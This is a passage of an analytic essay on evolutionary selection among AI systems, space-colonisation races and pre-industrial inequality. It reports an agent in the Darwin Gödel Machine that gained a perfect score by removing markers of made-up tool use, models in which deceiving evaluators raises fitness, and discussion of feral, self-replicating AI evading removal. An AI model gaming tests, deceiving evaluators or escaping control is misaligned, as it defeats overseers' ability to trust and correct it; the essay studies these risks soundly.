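In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Current uses of evolution in AI are of the breeder type. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, researchers have improved prompts by repeated variation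 and selection, and one such search rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning. Developers and benchmarks shaped most of these systems.

The two camps disagree mainly about how close an ecosystem is. Müller told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI would be "particularly hard to control", and Müller and colleagues think it could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that feral AI would be a serious threat, because selection favours whatever is best at evading removal. He points out that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. But he thinks AI is further from escaping its breeders than Müller and colleagues suggest.

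Feral agents would compete for computing time and money. An agent that earned enough to cover its costs would no longer need an owner, but it would still have to rent hardware, and the rent would go to whoever owned the machines. Only agents that stole computing time or bought their own machines would escape dependence on hardware owners.

### Harris's tree of designs

A case between breeding and ferality is already emerging, because AI increasingly helps to design its own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a world in which AI systems do all the designing but people still decide which systems get hardware.

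In biological evolution, mutations are small and a later one can reverse an earlier one. Harris assumes instead that each new AI can differ greatly from its parent and that no design ever recurs. The possible designs therefore form an endlessly branching tree. If yₘ(t) is the amount of computing power running design m in generation t, then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

The fitness fₘ of design m is the computing power that people allocate to its successors for each unit m had. Qₙₘ is the probability that m produces design n as a successor. If a design has 100 machines and a fitness of 3, its successors get 300 machines. If it produces one successor design 80% of the time and another 20%, they get 240 and 60 machines.

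People control f but not Q. They can refuse to run a successor, but they can't dictate what an AI will design.

A lineage's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the geometric average, over a very long time, of the factor by which the whole lineage multiplies each generation. Suppose two designs, A and B, start with equal hardware. Customers like A so much that its immediate successors get five times its hardware, but these successors are mediocre, and the lineage only doubles each generation after that. B's lineage multiplies by 2.2 every generation, so it eventually overtakes A's.

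| Generation | Lineage A's share | Lineage B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% |

A has more than twice B's initial fitness, but B takes over because its lineage exponent is higher (2.2 versus 2). The shares would be the same if the stock of hardware were fixed and people cut every allocation in the same proportion. Harris proves more generally that a lineage's share approaches 100% whenever its exponent is higher than that of everything else combined.

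An owner who looked only at the first generation would conclude that A had won. People who control the hardware can end any lineage, but to choose well they need to forecast what an AI's distant descendants will be like.

Harris's model makes a takeover more likely than it would be in a real market, because every lineage follows the growth law with p = 1 and none recovers when it becomes rare. The model also leaves out alliances, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages. The borrowing that Boudry and Friederich describe would make the lineages Harris tracks harder to tell apart.

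### Why successful models might get worse

Selection doesn't guarantee that AI will become fitter over time. In populations with exact inheritance, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean fitness, according to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5.

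That calculation leaves out redesign. If successors are on average 0.6 less fit than their parents, the average falls to 1.9 even though selection favoured the fitter half. In an extreme case, each AI designs only one successor, slightly less fit than itself. Selection then has no effect because there are no alternatives to choose between, and fitness can decline to zero.

Harris finds a condition that prevents this. Every design must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only reproduces itself exactly. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any design can reach, because once a good design appears, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate and worse designs fall behind.

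If each design has probability η of producing a successor at least as good as itself, the long-run geometric average of fitness is guaranteed only to stay above η times the maximum. If η is 10% and the maximum is 5, this floor is 0.5, and average fitness can rise and fall forever.

AI developers do something like locking when they keep an old model available after releasing a new one, because customers who prefer the old model can stay with it. When a developer retires a model, its fitness drops to zero no matter how many people still want it.

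Locking also does not guarantee good results if fitness has no upper limit. A new design could be so much fitter than all earlier ones that their locked copies became a negligible share of the population. If many of the new design's successors were useless, useless models could again make up a large share of the population.

### Selection for deception

Fitness in Harris's model is whatever people reward, which may differ from what is good for them. He considers a case in which people allocate hardware partly by judgment, and an AI can gain it either by being capable or by deceiving its evaluators. Fitness is then the sum of the two contributions:

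f = capability + deception

If the two traits evolve independently and the locking condition holds, both approach their maximum. For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 8 to fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable, honest lineage has a fitness of 8, while an equally capable but maximally deceptive lineage has a fitness of 10. The deceptive lineage grows 25% relative to the honest one each generation, so if they start at equal size, it is about 87 times as large after 20 generations.

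Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that schemes to get past human selection must already be selfish, so its scheming can't explain where selfishness came from. Harris's model avoids this objection because it needs no prior intention to deceive. If evaluators give higher scores to models whose answers hide mistakes, those models will spread whether or not they have goals of their own. Boudry and Friederich also point out that deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This objection seems stronger, because Harris's result depends on deception always adding to fitness. If evaluators caught enough deceptive models and cut off their hardware, deception would reduce fitness and selection would favour honesty.

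Harris suggests allocating hardware by objective tests instead of human judgment. Models could still learn to score well without doing useful work, but they would gain nothing by deceiving a person. This is easiest to do for work that a computer can check, and it helps less with advice or management, where human judgment may be the only available test.

### When the losers learn

So far, a lineage that falls behind has simply dwindled. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this with what happens in a population whose members can also learn.

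In Lo and Zhao's model, each agent chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and agents that chose the other leave no successors. If an action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it, because a lineage whose members all chose the same action would eventually be wiped out. Lo and Zhao suppose that the success rate of one action suddenly rises from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already follows the new ideal ratio, and the rest follow the old one. They then count the generations until the growth lost through outdated behaviour has fallen by 99%.

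| How the population adapts | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and learning that successors inherit | 22 |
| The same, plus one experimental variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

In these simulations, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, or a random fraction of up to half in one variant. Selection alone is slow because the well-adapted lineage has to grow from almost none of the population to nearly all of it. If it started ten times rarer, this would take roughly 28 more generations.

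Learning also changes which lineage survives. As the outdated lineage improves, the well-adapted one loses its advantage and selection between them weakens. According to the model's equations, the well-adapted lineage would typically grow only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 before the difference disappeared, whereas with selection alone it would take over completely. Fast learning can therefore keep incumbents in power, even if a rival found the better behaviour first.

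More experiments bring diminishing returns. Progress is only about a third faster with ten variants per generation than with one, because even the best variant can close at most half the gap. A company with ten times as much hardware for experiments might have a modest lead on problems like this. Adding variants keeps increasing the advantage only when a single attempt could nearly solve the whole problem, and even then each new variant adds less than the last.

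The same speed does harm if agents learn from a faulty evaluator. Suppose the evaluator rewards agents for choosing the action 55% of the time instead of 60%. The agents quickly settle on 55%, and extra experiments only get them there sooner. Selection still favours the rare lineage that chooses the action 60% of the time, but so weakly that the lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population.

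Lo and Zhao cite a real case of learning from a faulty evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed made-up tool use, without fixing the problem the test was supposed to measure.

Their model probably overstates how fast AI would adapt, because it assumes every attempt to change an AI moves it towards the evaluator's target, by varying distances. In reality, changes can also make an AI worse.

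### When copying is perfect

Evolution needs variation, which AI models can gain through learning and redesign but not through ordinary copying. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) notes that other researchers have already shown AI agents copying their own model files. Because these copies are exact, a lineage of them can grow without evolving.

Different models would still compete if each were copied exactly, but once one had displaced the rest, there would be no variation left for selection to act on. Further change would then come only from developers who could introduce new models.

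Hintze also experimented with very small language models that train their own successors, a process that does introduce errors. Selection raised the proportion of exact copies from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. In another set-up, where models passed on their contents directly, 12 populations independently stopped varying. Models that copied themselves perfectly took over because none of their successors had harmful errors, but they could no longer adapt. Harris's mathematics similarly implies that, under his locking condition with limited fitness, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population.

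When one of Hintze's experiments rewarded only fast replication, a variant that used few resources to reproduce but left no working successors supplied 99 of the 100 parents in one generation. The population died out in the next.

Training a successor to a capable model is still too expensive, and the successor loses too much of its parent's ability. Hintze tried it with one of the smallest general-purpose language models available. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the successor kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on benchmarks. He thinks a population of good successors is not yet feasible, though cheaper hardware could change this. He also thinks a large model trying to spread secretly would be easy to detect because it needs so much computing power. In an October 2026 study of replication by small models, Anthropic stated that no fully autonomous replicator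 exists.

### A lead that keeps changing hands

AI models can't yet sustain lineages on their own, so developers supply nearly all the new variants, and they do so quickly. The lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

A small growth advantage can't displace many rivals in seven weeks. A lineage that grew one percentage point a day faster than an equally large rival would reach only 62% of all copies in that time, but one that grew ten points a day faster would pass 99%. Frequent changes of leader therefore protect other lineages only while each leader's growth advantage is small.

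The index measures what models can do, which is an imperfect guide to how many copies people run. Customers may keep a cheaper or more familiar model after a better one appears, and the second-ranked model may be good enough for most of their work.

The distribution of power among companies could also stay stable while models turn over rapidly. A few AI developers could keep replacing their own models and take turns in the lead without any developer disappearing, like the coexisting branches in Lenski's flasks. A company that owned data centres could fall behind permanently and still earn money by renting them to the new leader.

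## Colonists competing at the edge of settled space

Owners of data centres can charge rent because courts and police enforce their property rights, but nobody could enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached yet. Interstellar colonists would therefore compete for resources that go to whoever lands first. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what such colonists would do after competing for a very long time. He asked whether aliens could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces, but he suggested that the same model might describe our own descendants.

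### Why the edge belongs to the fastest

In the model, useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, separated by almost empty space. A colonist sends a seed, which is any machine that can land at an oasis and grow into a colony. The colony builds up its resources and eventually launches seeds of its own. Technology has stopped improving and everyone has the same designs. The time from one landing to the next is

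T = s + δ + x/v

where s is how long the colony grows before launching, δ is the time a seed needs to stop at its destination, x is the distance it flies and v is its speed. The number of seeds from each colony that survive the flight is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is how many it must launch for one to survive. R rises with the length of the stay, and A rises with the distance.

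Colonists at the very front use whatever strategy gives the highest average speed, x/T, while keeping G at 1 or more. For example, suppose each hop is 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one seed in 100 survives. A colony can launch 50 seeds after a stay of four years, 100 after five and 200 after six. For simplicity, the stay includes the time needed to stop.

| Years at each oasis | Surviving seeds per colony | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
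|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 20 | More than 2 | 0.25 |

The four-year lineage dies out. The six-year lineage doubles its colonies each generation, but a variant that leaves after five years gets ahead of it and takes the next empty oases. After 10,000 years, the five-year lineage is 4,000 light-years from home and the 20-year lineage only 2,500. The 20-year lineage may own far more colonies, but none are at the edge.

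In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about the year one million, Hanson concluded that on average only one of all the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to found a colony. A Malthusian village stops growing because it runs out of land, but frontier colonists only replace themselves even with unclaimed stars ahead, because any that stayed long enough to multiply would lose their place at the frontier. They also have little to spare for comfort, and Hanson compared their lives to those of wild animals and of most humans who have lived at subsistence.

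Competition also determines what colonists build. If the risk per light-year is constant and only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, a seed twice as resistant to damage has one chance in a million. Doubling its resistance again raises that to one in a thousand. Colonists would therefore spend up to a million times the resources on a seed with the first improvement, and up to a thousand times more again on one with the second.

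### What the wave leaves behind

Even good colonists have bad luck and fall behind, where other seeds may already have taken the best oases. Hanson describes their choices with the equation

U = G × Q × U′

where U is the value of landing at an oasis now, Q is the chance that the next oasis is still empty, and U′ is the value of landing there. Colonists choose the stay, distance, speed and toughness of their seeds to make the right-hand side as large as possible. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, being nearer the edge is always worth more.

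In the long run, each generation of colonists behind the edge stays longer at its oases, has more surviving descendants and falls further back. But colonists abandon any resource that grows too slowly to help them catch up, so collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might take too long to be worthwhile.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning tree trunks almost untouched. The wave of colonists would leave behind abandoned mines and launchers, wrecked seeds, a few overlooked oases, and large amounts of unused matter and energy.

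A slower wave of colonists with different preferences could then use what the fast ones had left. The lineage that pauses for 20 years travels at 62.5% of the speed of the five-year lineage. If both spread in every direction, the slower lineage reaches about 24% as much space in the same time, but it could live well there on resources its faster rivals didn't want. Hanson mentions slower waves as a complication but leaves them out of the main model.

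The model doesn't estimate what share of the resources colonists would burn, although the title of his paper suggests enormous waste. Colonists racing at the frontier could consume most of what is valuable or only a tiny fraction of it, and either outcome would be consistent with the model.

### The slower lineage can inherit the interior

The 2008 chapter adds settlers who stop racing. If a launch leaves some equipment behind, the remaining colonists can give up on the frontier and develop their oasis. Hanson assumes that colonists can defend even a moderately developed oasis with far fewer resources than an invader would need. They might then keep it indefinitely.

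A lineage's share of the interior depends on how many oases it passed through and how often it left settlers. Suppose lineage A makes up 90% of the colonies on the frontier but leaves settlers at only 1% of its oases. Lineage B makes up the other 10% and leaves settlers at half. Of every 1,000 oases the frontier passes, A settles nine and B settles 50, so B holds about 85% of the settled oases. If both then spread into the deserted oases around them at the same rate, B keeps that share, even though A still dominates the frontier.

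Leaving settlers behind uses resources that could have gone into more or better seeds, so selection at the frontier works against it. Hanson expects this pressure to be weak, because a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the edge. B's habit in the example takes a much larger share of its resources, so B might lose its place on the frontier sooner, though it would keep what it had already settled.

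The frontier might also divide among cooperating groups. Hanson describes "threads", groups of related colonists that exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Better-run threads slowly take over more of the frontier. Competition would then select for cooperation within groups as well as for speed.

All this assumes that weapons can't easily destroy an oasis from far away. Hanson thinks such weapons might be practical, though they would destroy the oasis's resources instead of capturing them. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

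### The last chance to agree

A civilisation could avoid the race if it controlled who left and what they were like. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson says the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules, but it loses this ability as its progress slows.

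Suppose rebels leave at an average of 0.4 times light speed, and the authorities start chasing them 100 years later.

| Pursuers' average speed | Length of the chase | Distance from home when they catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 of light speed | 400 years | 200 light-years |
| 0.41 of light speed | 4,000 years | 1,640 light-years |
| 0.40 of light speed | They never catch up | – |

During a 4,000-year chase, the rebels would found many colonies and send seeds in other directions. Once technology stops improving, even a short head start can be permanent. Any authority that wanted to forbid the race would have to establish control before then, and Hanson imagines it keeping all colonists' preferences nearly identical for a million years.

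### Race first, save later

Frontier colonists can compete without wanting speed for its own sake. A lineage that wanted to fill the galaxy with good lives could race as hard as its rivals until nothing was left to claim, and only then use its stars for that purpose. It would be using its rivals' strategy for its own ends, as in Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

How far a colonist falls behind depends far more on when it spends resources on enjoyment than on whether it does. If it stays one extra year at every oasis to enjoy itself, its average speed falls from 0.40 to 0.385 of light speed, and it drops about 150 light-years behind in 10,000 years. If it only carries instructions to enjoy itself later, they might lengthen the journey by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, that would put it a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the delays colonists would suffer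 by chance.

The expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race to settle them will end. This handicap may therefore never matter, though in an endless universe it eventually would.

This plan works only if colonists still want good lives after billions of years of acting as if they wanted only speed. Biological colonists would probably change during that time. Software can compare redundant copies of its instructions and correct errors, so AI colonists could have much more stable goals, unless they redesigned themselves to go faster. The plan also doesn't protect the resources that every lineage burns during the race, so it could preserve a patient lineage's values without preserving much of the nearby galaxy.

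### A few long jumps

Selection needs many generations. If each generation travels 10 light-years, a lineage needs about 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. A variant that left 1% more successors in each generation would gain on its rivals by about 2% over two generations and by a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that two or three generations of probes could reach every accessible star. Because the space between galaxies is nearly empty, reaching a more distant galaxy mainly takes longer. They propose taking Mercury apart over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, then using the energy collected to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a machine that can copy itself from local materials and weighs 30 grams, including its AI.

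| Rocket used to slow down | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Reachable galaxies | Launch time using all the collected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.50 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.80 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey. The dust assumptions are more fragile. Armstrong and Sandberg say if large dust particles were ten times as common as they estimate, reaching galaxies outside our local group would become difficult.

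Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that expanding in only a few generations gives colonists little opportunity to evolve towards wasteful expansion and makes the project easier to control centrally. The same technology helps small groups escape. A religious movement, an oppressed minority or a gang of criminals would need only a few probes, and if it had a long enough lead, the expansion of space could prevent anyone from catching it. They suggest that a dominant group might therefore send "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for those galaxies.

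Cheap long-range travel could let minorities escape and settle throughout the universe, or let a single group claim nearly all of it. A group that launched everywhere before others were able to would have a very large advantage.

*Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, objects that direct launches might lose to probes that copy themselves in flight. Such a probe could collect matter, copy itself and improve its design on the way, and its copies could then arrive all over a galaxy at about the same time. An inert probe that did none of this but arrived 10,000 years earlier could have spread at most 10,000 light-years from its landing point, so in a galaxy the size of ours it would still lose most of the stars. In that case, there would be generations of probes during the flight, and selection for speed would return.

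But a commenter on the post points out that to collect fuel on the way, the probe must either stop or accelerate everything it picks up to its own speed. The post's author replies that if stops are rare, the probe might still average more than 90% of the speed of light. Nobody has shown that the moving design would work, so it weakens the case for direct launches only if its engineering problems can be solved.

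### What extra speed costs

Near the speed of light, a probe needs much more energy to arrive only slightly sooner. Travelling at 0.999 of light speed instead of 0.99 takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy. A trip of a million light-years takes more than a million years at either speed, and the faster probe arrives only about 9,000 years sooner.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, derived a simple formula for the trade-off. Suppose colonists turn a fraction f of a stock of matter into probes and convert the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at

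v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light.

| Share of matter burned as fuel | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Years to travel a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.436 | 2,294,000 |
| 50% | 0.866 | 1,155,000 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 1,005,000 |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 1,000,050 |

Burning 99% instead of 90% leaves a tenth as many probes and gets them there only about 5,000 years earlier, though that could still decide who arrives first. Dust and radiation eventually limit how fast colonists can race, because they destroy any probe that travels too fast.

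The matter used to launch probes can also be small compared with what colonists will gain. Sandberg estimates that one solar system's worth of mass and energy could send about 540 billion tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of 10^15 stars, roughly the number in a supercluster of galaxies. He concludes that the need for speed alone would not lead colonists to waste a significant share of the universe.

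His results on who wins are less reassuring for anyone who wants power to stay divided. If two groups start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything. It sends the same probes to the same targets as the poorer group, but uses its extra resources to make each probe slightly faster. A group with 51% of the resources could beat a group with 49% to every star, much as lineage A displaced lineage B with a 1% advantage in the earlier machine-rental example.

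The poorer group has some chance if it can keep its plans secret, launch early or concentrate on a few targets. Its chances improve further if both groups can reach the maximum safe speed, because luck then decides some of the races. In that case, physical limits on speed would help keep power divided.

A group of colonists could also stop on the way to collect more fuel. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group flies directly to a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group that can reach only 0.55 of light speed would take about 360 years. If it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years. The pause has to last more than seven years to be worthwhile and less than 40 to keep the rich group from getting too far ahead. Stopping is therefore a handicap only when the added speed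 doesn't make up for the delay. The rich group's mistake in this example is that it doesn't seize the nearby systems itself.

### Sending more ships

Once probes can't go any faster, rivals might try to win by sending more of them. Suppose two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each wins a share equal to its share of the total resources they burn. If both care only about how much they finally own, each does best by burning half of what it has when the other does the same. They then divide the new galaxy equally, as they could have done by agreement without burning anything.

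If n rivals start out equal, each burns a fraction (n − 1)/n of its holdings, so ten rivals would each burn 90%. In this example, dividing power evenly among more rivals leads them to destroy a larger share of the holdings that power depends on.

But the example assumes that extra ships always win extra territory. If the first settlers to reach a star can defend it with few resources, later ships gain nothing. Sandberg argues that settlers could also threaten to destroy their own resources if attacked, which would leave an invader worse off. Colonists would then waste resources only in the race to arrive first, where sending many ships might still improve their odds.

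How much of the galaxy survives a race also depends on how fast colonists can use up a star. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so colonists who spend all its light on launches for 1,000 years use only a ten-millionth of what it will produce. If they can convert the star's mass directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes a mature civilisation can, they could burn much more of it before the race ends. Nobody knows whether that is possible on such a scale. Without it, most of the galaxy would probably survive even a badly coordinated race.

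### Orders that arrive too late

If a rebellion began 1,000 light-years away, a government on Earth would hear about it 1,000 years later, and its orders would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. Orders take even longer to reach a frontier that is moving away. If the frontier is already 1,000 light-years from Earth, a message takes about 1,700 years to catch up with it when it advances at 0.4 of light speed, and 100,000 years when it advances at 0.99 of light speed.

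The fastest lineage could lead the expansion from start to finish and still rule very little of the space it had crossed. Its colonies at the edge can claim new stars, but they can't easily return to conquer a defended interior, and every year they spend trying reduces their lead. They are also poorly placed to tax or govern settled systems.

The interior could therefore stay divided among many independent systems, even if one lineage had settled them all. Within each system, though, a single ruler or AI could hold all the power. Hanson and Sandberg each model a colony as a unit and leave out its internal politics.

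Light-speed delay makes it harder to command distant colonies than to plan for them in advance. The people who launch the first probes could give them all the same instructions, including to stop anyone from building rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a single decision-maker could set such a programme and make it unchangeable. If the probes obeyed, the result might meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even though no one would still be issuing orders. Sandberg warns that bad rules, or none at all, could cause enormous waste once colonies are too far apart to coordinate.

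## Subsistence and elite power in agrarian societies

Agrarian societies provide real cases of rulers governing people who live at subsistence, a relationship that the models of space colonies leave out. Before industrialisation, most farmers lived fairly close to subsistence, some in villages with no authority above them and others under emperors, colonial governors or rival lords.

### How unequal a poor society can be

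If everyone in a society is barely surviving, there is nothing for an elite to take. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011) used this observation to derive an upper limit on inequality, which they call the inequality possibility frontier. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when one person receives everything.

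In their example, 100 people each need 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050, one ruler can take 60 units and leave everyone else at subsistence, which gives a Gini of only 0.047. If total income rises to 2,000, the ruler can take 1,010, and the Gini rises to 0.495.

When there are two classes and everyone within a class earns the same, the Gini is the upper class's share of income minus its share of the population. Suppose mean income is α times subsistence, the upper class is a fraction ε of the population, and everyone else gets exactly subsistence. The highest possible Gini is then

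G* = ((α − 1) ÷ α) × (1 − ε)

If the elite is tiny, this limit is (α − 1)/α, which is the surplus as a share of all income. The limit is 0.2 when mean income is 1.25 times subsistence, 0.5 when it is twice subsistence and 0.9 when it is ten times subsistence. If one person owned all the inputs that the 625 AI copies share in the earlier example, the Gini for the copies and their owner together would be just under 0.5.

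Milanovic and colleagues define the extraction ratio as a society's actual Gini divided by its highest possible Gini. They estimate it for 28 societies, mostly from tables that list each social class with its size and average income.

| Society | Mean income as a multiple of subsistence | Highest possible Gini | Estimated Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 0.526 | 0.394 | 75% |
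| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.530 | 0.367 | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.788 | 0.450 | 57% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 0.852 | 0.611 | 72% |
| Moghul India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.434 | 0.489 | 113% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 0.669 | 0.321 | 48% |

The average extraction ratio was 77%, compared with 44% for the modern countries in roughly the same territories. Elites in poor societies therefore usually took most of what they could. This is not always visible in the ordinary Gini. China in 1880 had an estimated Gini of 0.245, slightly lower than Sweden's in 2000, but its extraction ratio was 55% and Sweden's was 28%.

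A ratio above 100% should not be sustainable, because people who stay below subsistence die. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be wrong or that some people were temporarily living below subsistence. They identify all four societies with ratios of about 100% or more as colonies.

Extraction ratios also depend on what counts as subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues used $300 a year at 1990 prices, while the economic historian Angus Maddison used $400, which would raise Rome's ratio from 75% to about 107%. Comparisons between equally poor societies are safer, and they show large differences. Mean income was about 1.8 times subsistence in both Moghul India and China, but the extraction ratio was twice as high in India.

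A later study, *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies*, expanded the evidence to 41 social tables. It again found higher extraction in colonies, and lower extraction in countries that were more densely populated or less urbanised. Milanović speculates in *What's with population density* that density itself reduces inequality and raises the incomes of the poor. If so, a crowded population could be poor without being easy to exploit, but the correlation alone can't establish that density is the cause.

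The extraction ratio measures how much elites take from everyone else, not how they divide power among themselves. If mean income is twice subsistence, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 when a single ruler takes the whole surplus and 0.495 when 10,000 rival lords in a country of one million split it equally. High extraction can therefore exist under either a dictatorship or a violent contest among thousands of landowners.

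### The Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population but left the farmland intact. If the value of the last worker is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, as in the earlier example of AI copies, losing half the workers raises that value by 41%. Landlords have to pay workers this increase if they compete for them, but can keep it if they can prevent workers from leaving.

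In England, wages rose despite Parliament's efforts to hold them down, and serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land, declined. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Postan, and later North and Thomas, argued that the scarcity of labour itself freed the peasants. Survivors could take over vacant farms or find work in towns, so a lord who treated them badly would lose them.

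In much of eastern Europe, lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries, although labour was scarce there too. Domar (1969) explained in *The Causes of Slavery* why scarcity might have this effect. Suppose good land is so plentiful that any family can start a farm. Workers will then accept no wage below what they could produce on their own farms, and an employer who pays this much has nothing left. Even if a landowning class held all the land, it would gain little, because landowners would still bid against one another for workers. But if the government forbids peasants to move, the bidding stops, and each landowner can take whatever his peasants produce above subsistence.

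Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. His model doesn't explain the politics that determine which two it has. The American North, for example, had plenty of land, and most of its farmers were free and worked for themselves.

His main case is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595. It couldn't pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land to live on. But peasants were leaving central Russia for better soil along the Volga, which Moscow had begun to conquer in 1552, so the soldiers had too few people to farm their estates.

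The landowners disagreed about whether peasants should be free to move. Great magnates wanted free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection. Lesser landowners kept losing workers to them and wanted a ban. Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars that followed his dynasty weakened the magnates, and the peasants lost their most powerful allies. Peasant villages also opposed departures, because those who stayed had to pay the taxes of those who left. As late as the early 19th century, Russian novelists described a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned more often than by the size of his land.

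Domar admitted that his theory could not explain why serfdom failed to return to England after the plague. He considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. He suggested instead that some estates had lost many more people than others. The landlords who had lost the most would have wanted peasants to be free to move, at least for a while, so landlords could not have united behind a ban on movement.

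In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner went further and rejected every claim that the balance between land and labour affected serfdom, according to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018). In what became known as the Brenner debate, he argued that the outcome depended on the relative strength of lords and peasants, including how well peasant communities could resist. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* presents a formal model of Domar's idea in which the initial ownership of land also matters.

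The different outcomes in England and eastern Europe show that labour scarcity alone does not free workers, but not that it has no effect. Scarcity gives workers more to gain from being free to move and landlords more to gain from stopping them. The comparison is also inexact, because Domar attributes Russia's labour shortage mainly to conquest, taxation and war, and serfdom came there two to three centuries after the plague. In Poland-Lithuania, he could not establish whether migration had caused serfdom or peasants had migrated to escape it.

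### When owning people stops paying

Domar also worked out that a landowner would free his workers if a free worker's extra output exceeded the extra cost of employing him. Suppose a free worker produces 12 sacks of grain a year, a serf produces 10, and each needs 4 to live on.

| Wage of a free worker | Landowner's gain from a free worker | Landowner's gain from a serf |
|---|---|---|
| 9 sacks (labour is scarce) | 3 sacks | 6 sacks |
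| 4 sacks (wages are at subsistence) | 8 sacks | 6 sacks |

Population growth eventually lowers the free wage to subsistence. Owning people then becomes pointless, because the landowner can hire free workers for almost the same cost and live on the rent from his land. As Domar put it, slaves "become free provided they stay poor". Hanson used similar reasoning to argue that slavery would bring little profit in an economy of emulations.

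Mass subsistence can therefore end serfdom while leaving the elite in power. A landowner no longer needs to stop a worker from leaving if every other landowner pays the same low wage and there is no empty land to farm. But Domar recognised that serfdom could last long after its original cause had disappeared. Owners might keep serfs for prestige or because they found them more reliable than hired workers.

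### Crops that rulers can seize

Domar takes the government's power to tax and coerce as given. The traditional explanation of how governments got that power is that better farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus supported rulers. This is hard to reconcile with Malthusian population growth, since the number of farmers should have grown until they consumed the extra food.

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) proposes that states arose where food was easy to take. Farmers harvest cereals at a particular time of year and have to store them until the next harvest, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone needs it, and once dug up it soon rots and is heavy to transport.

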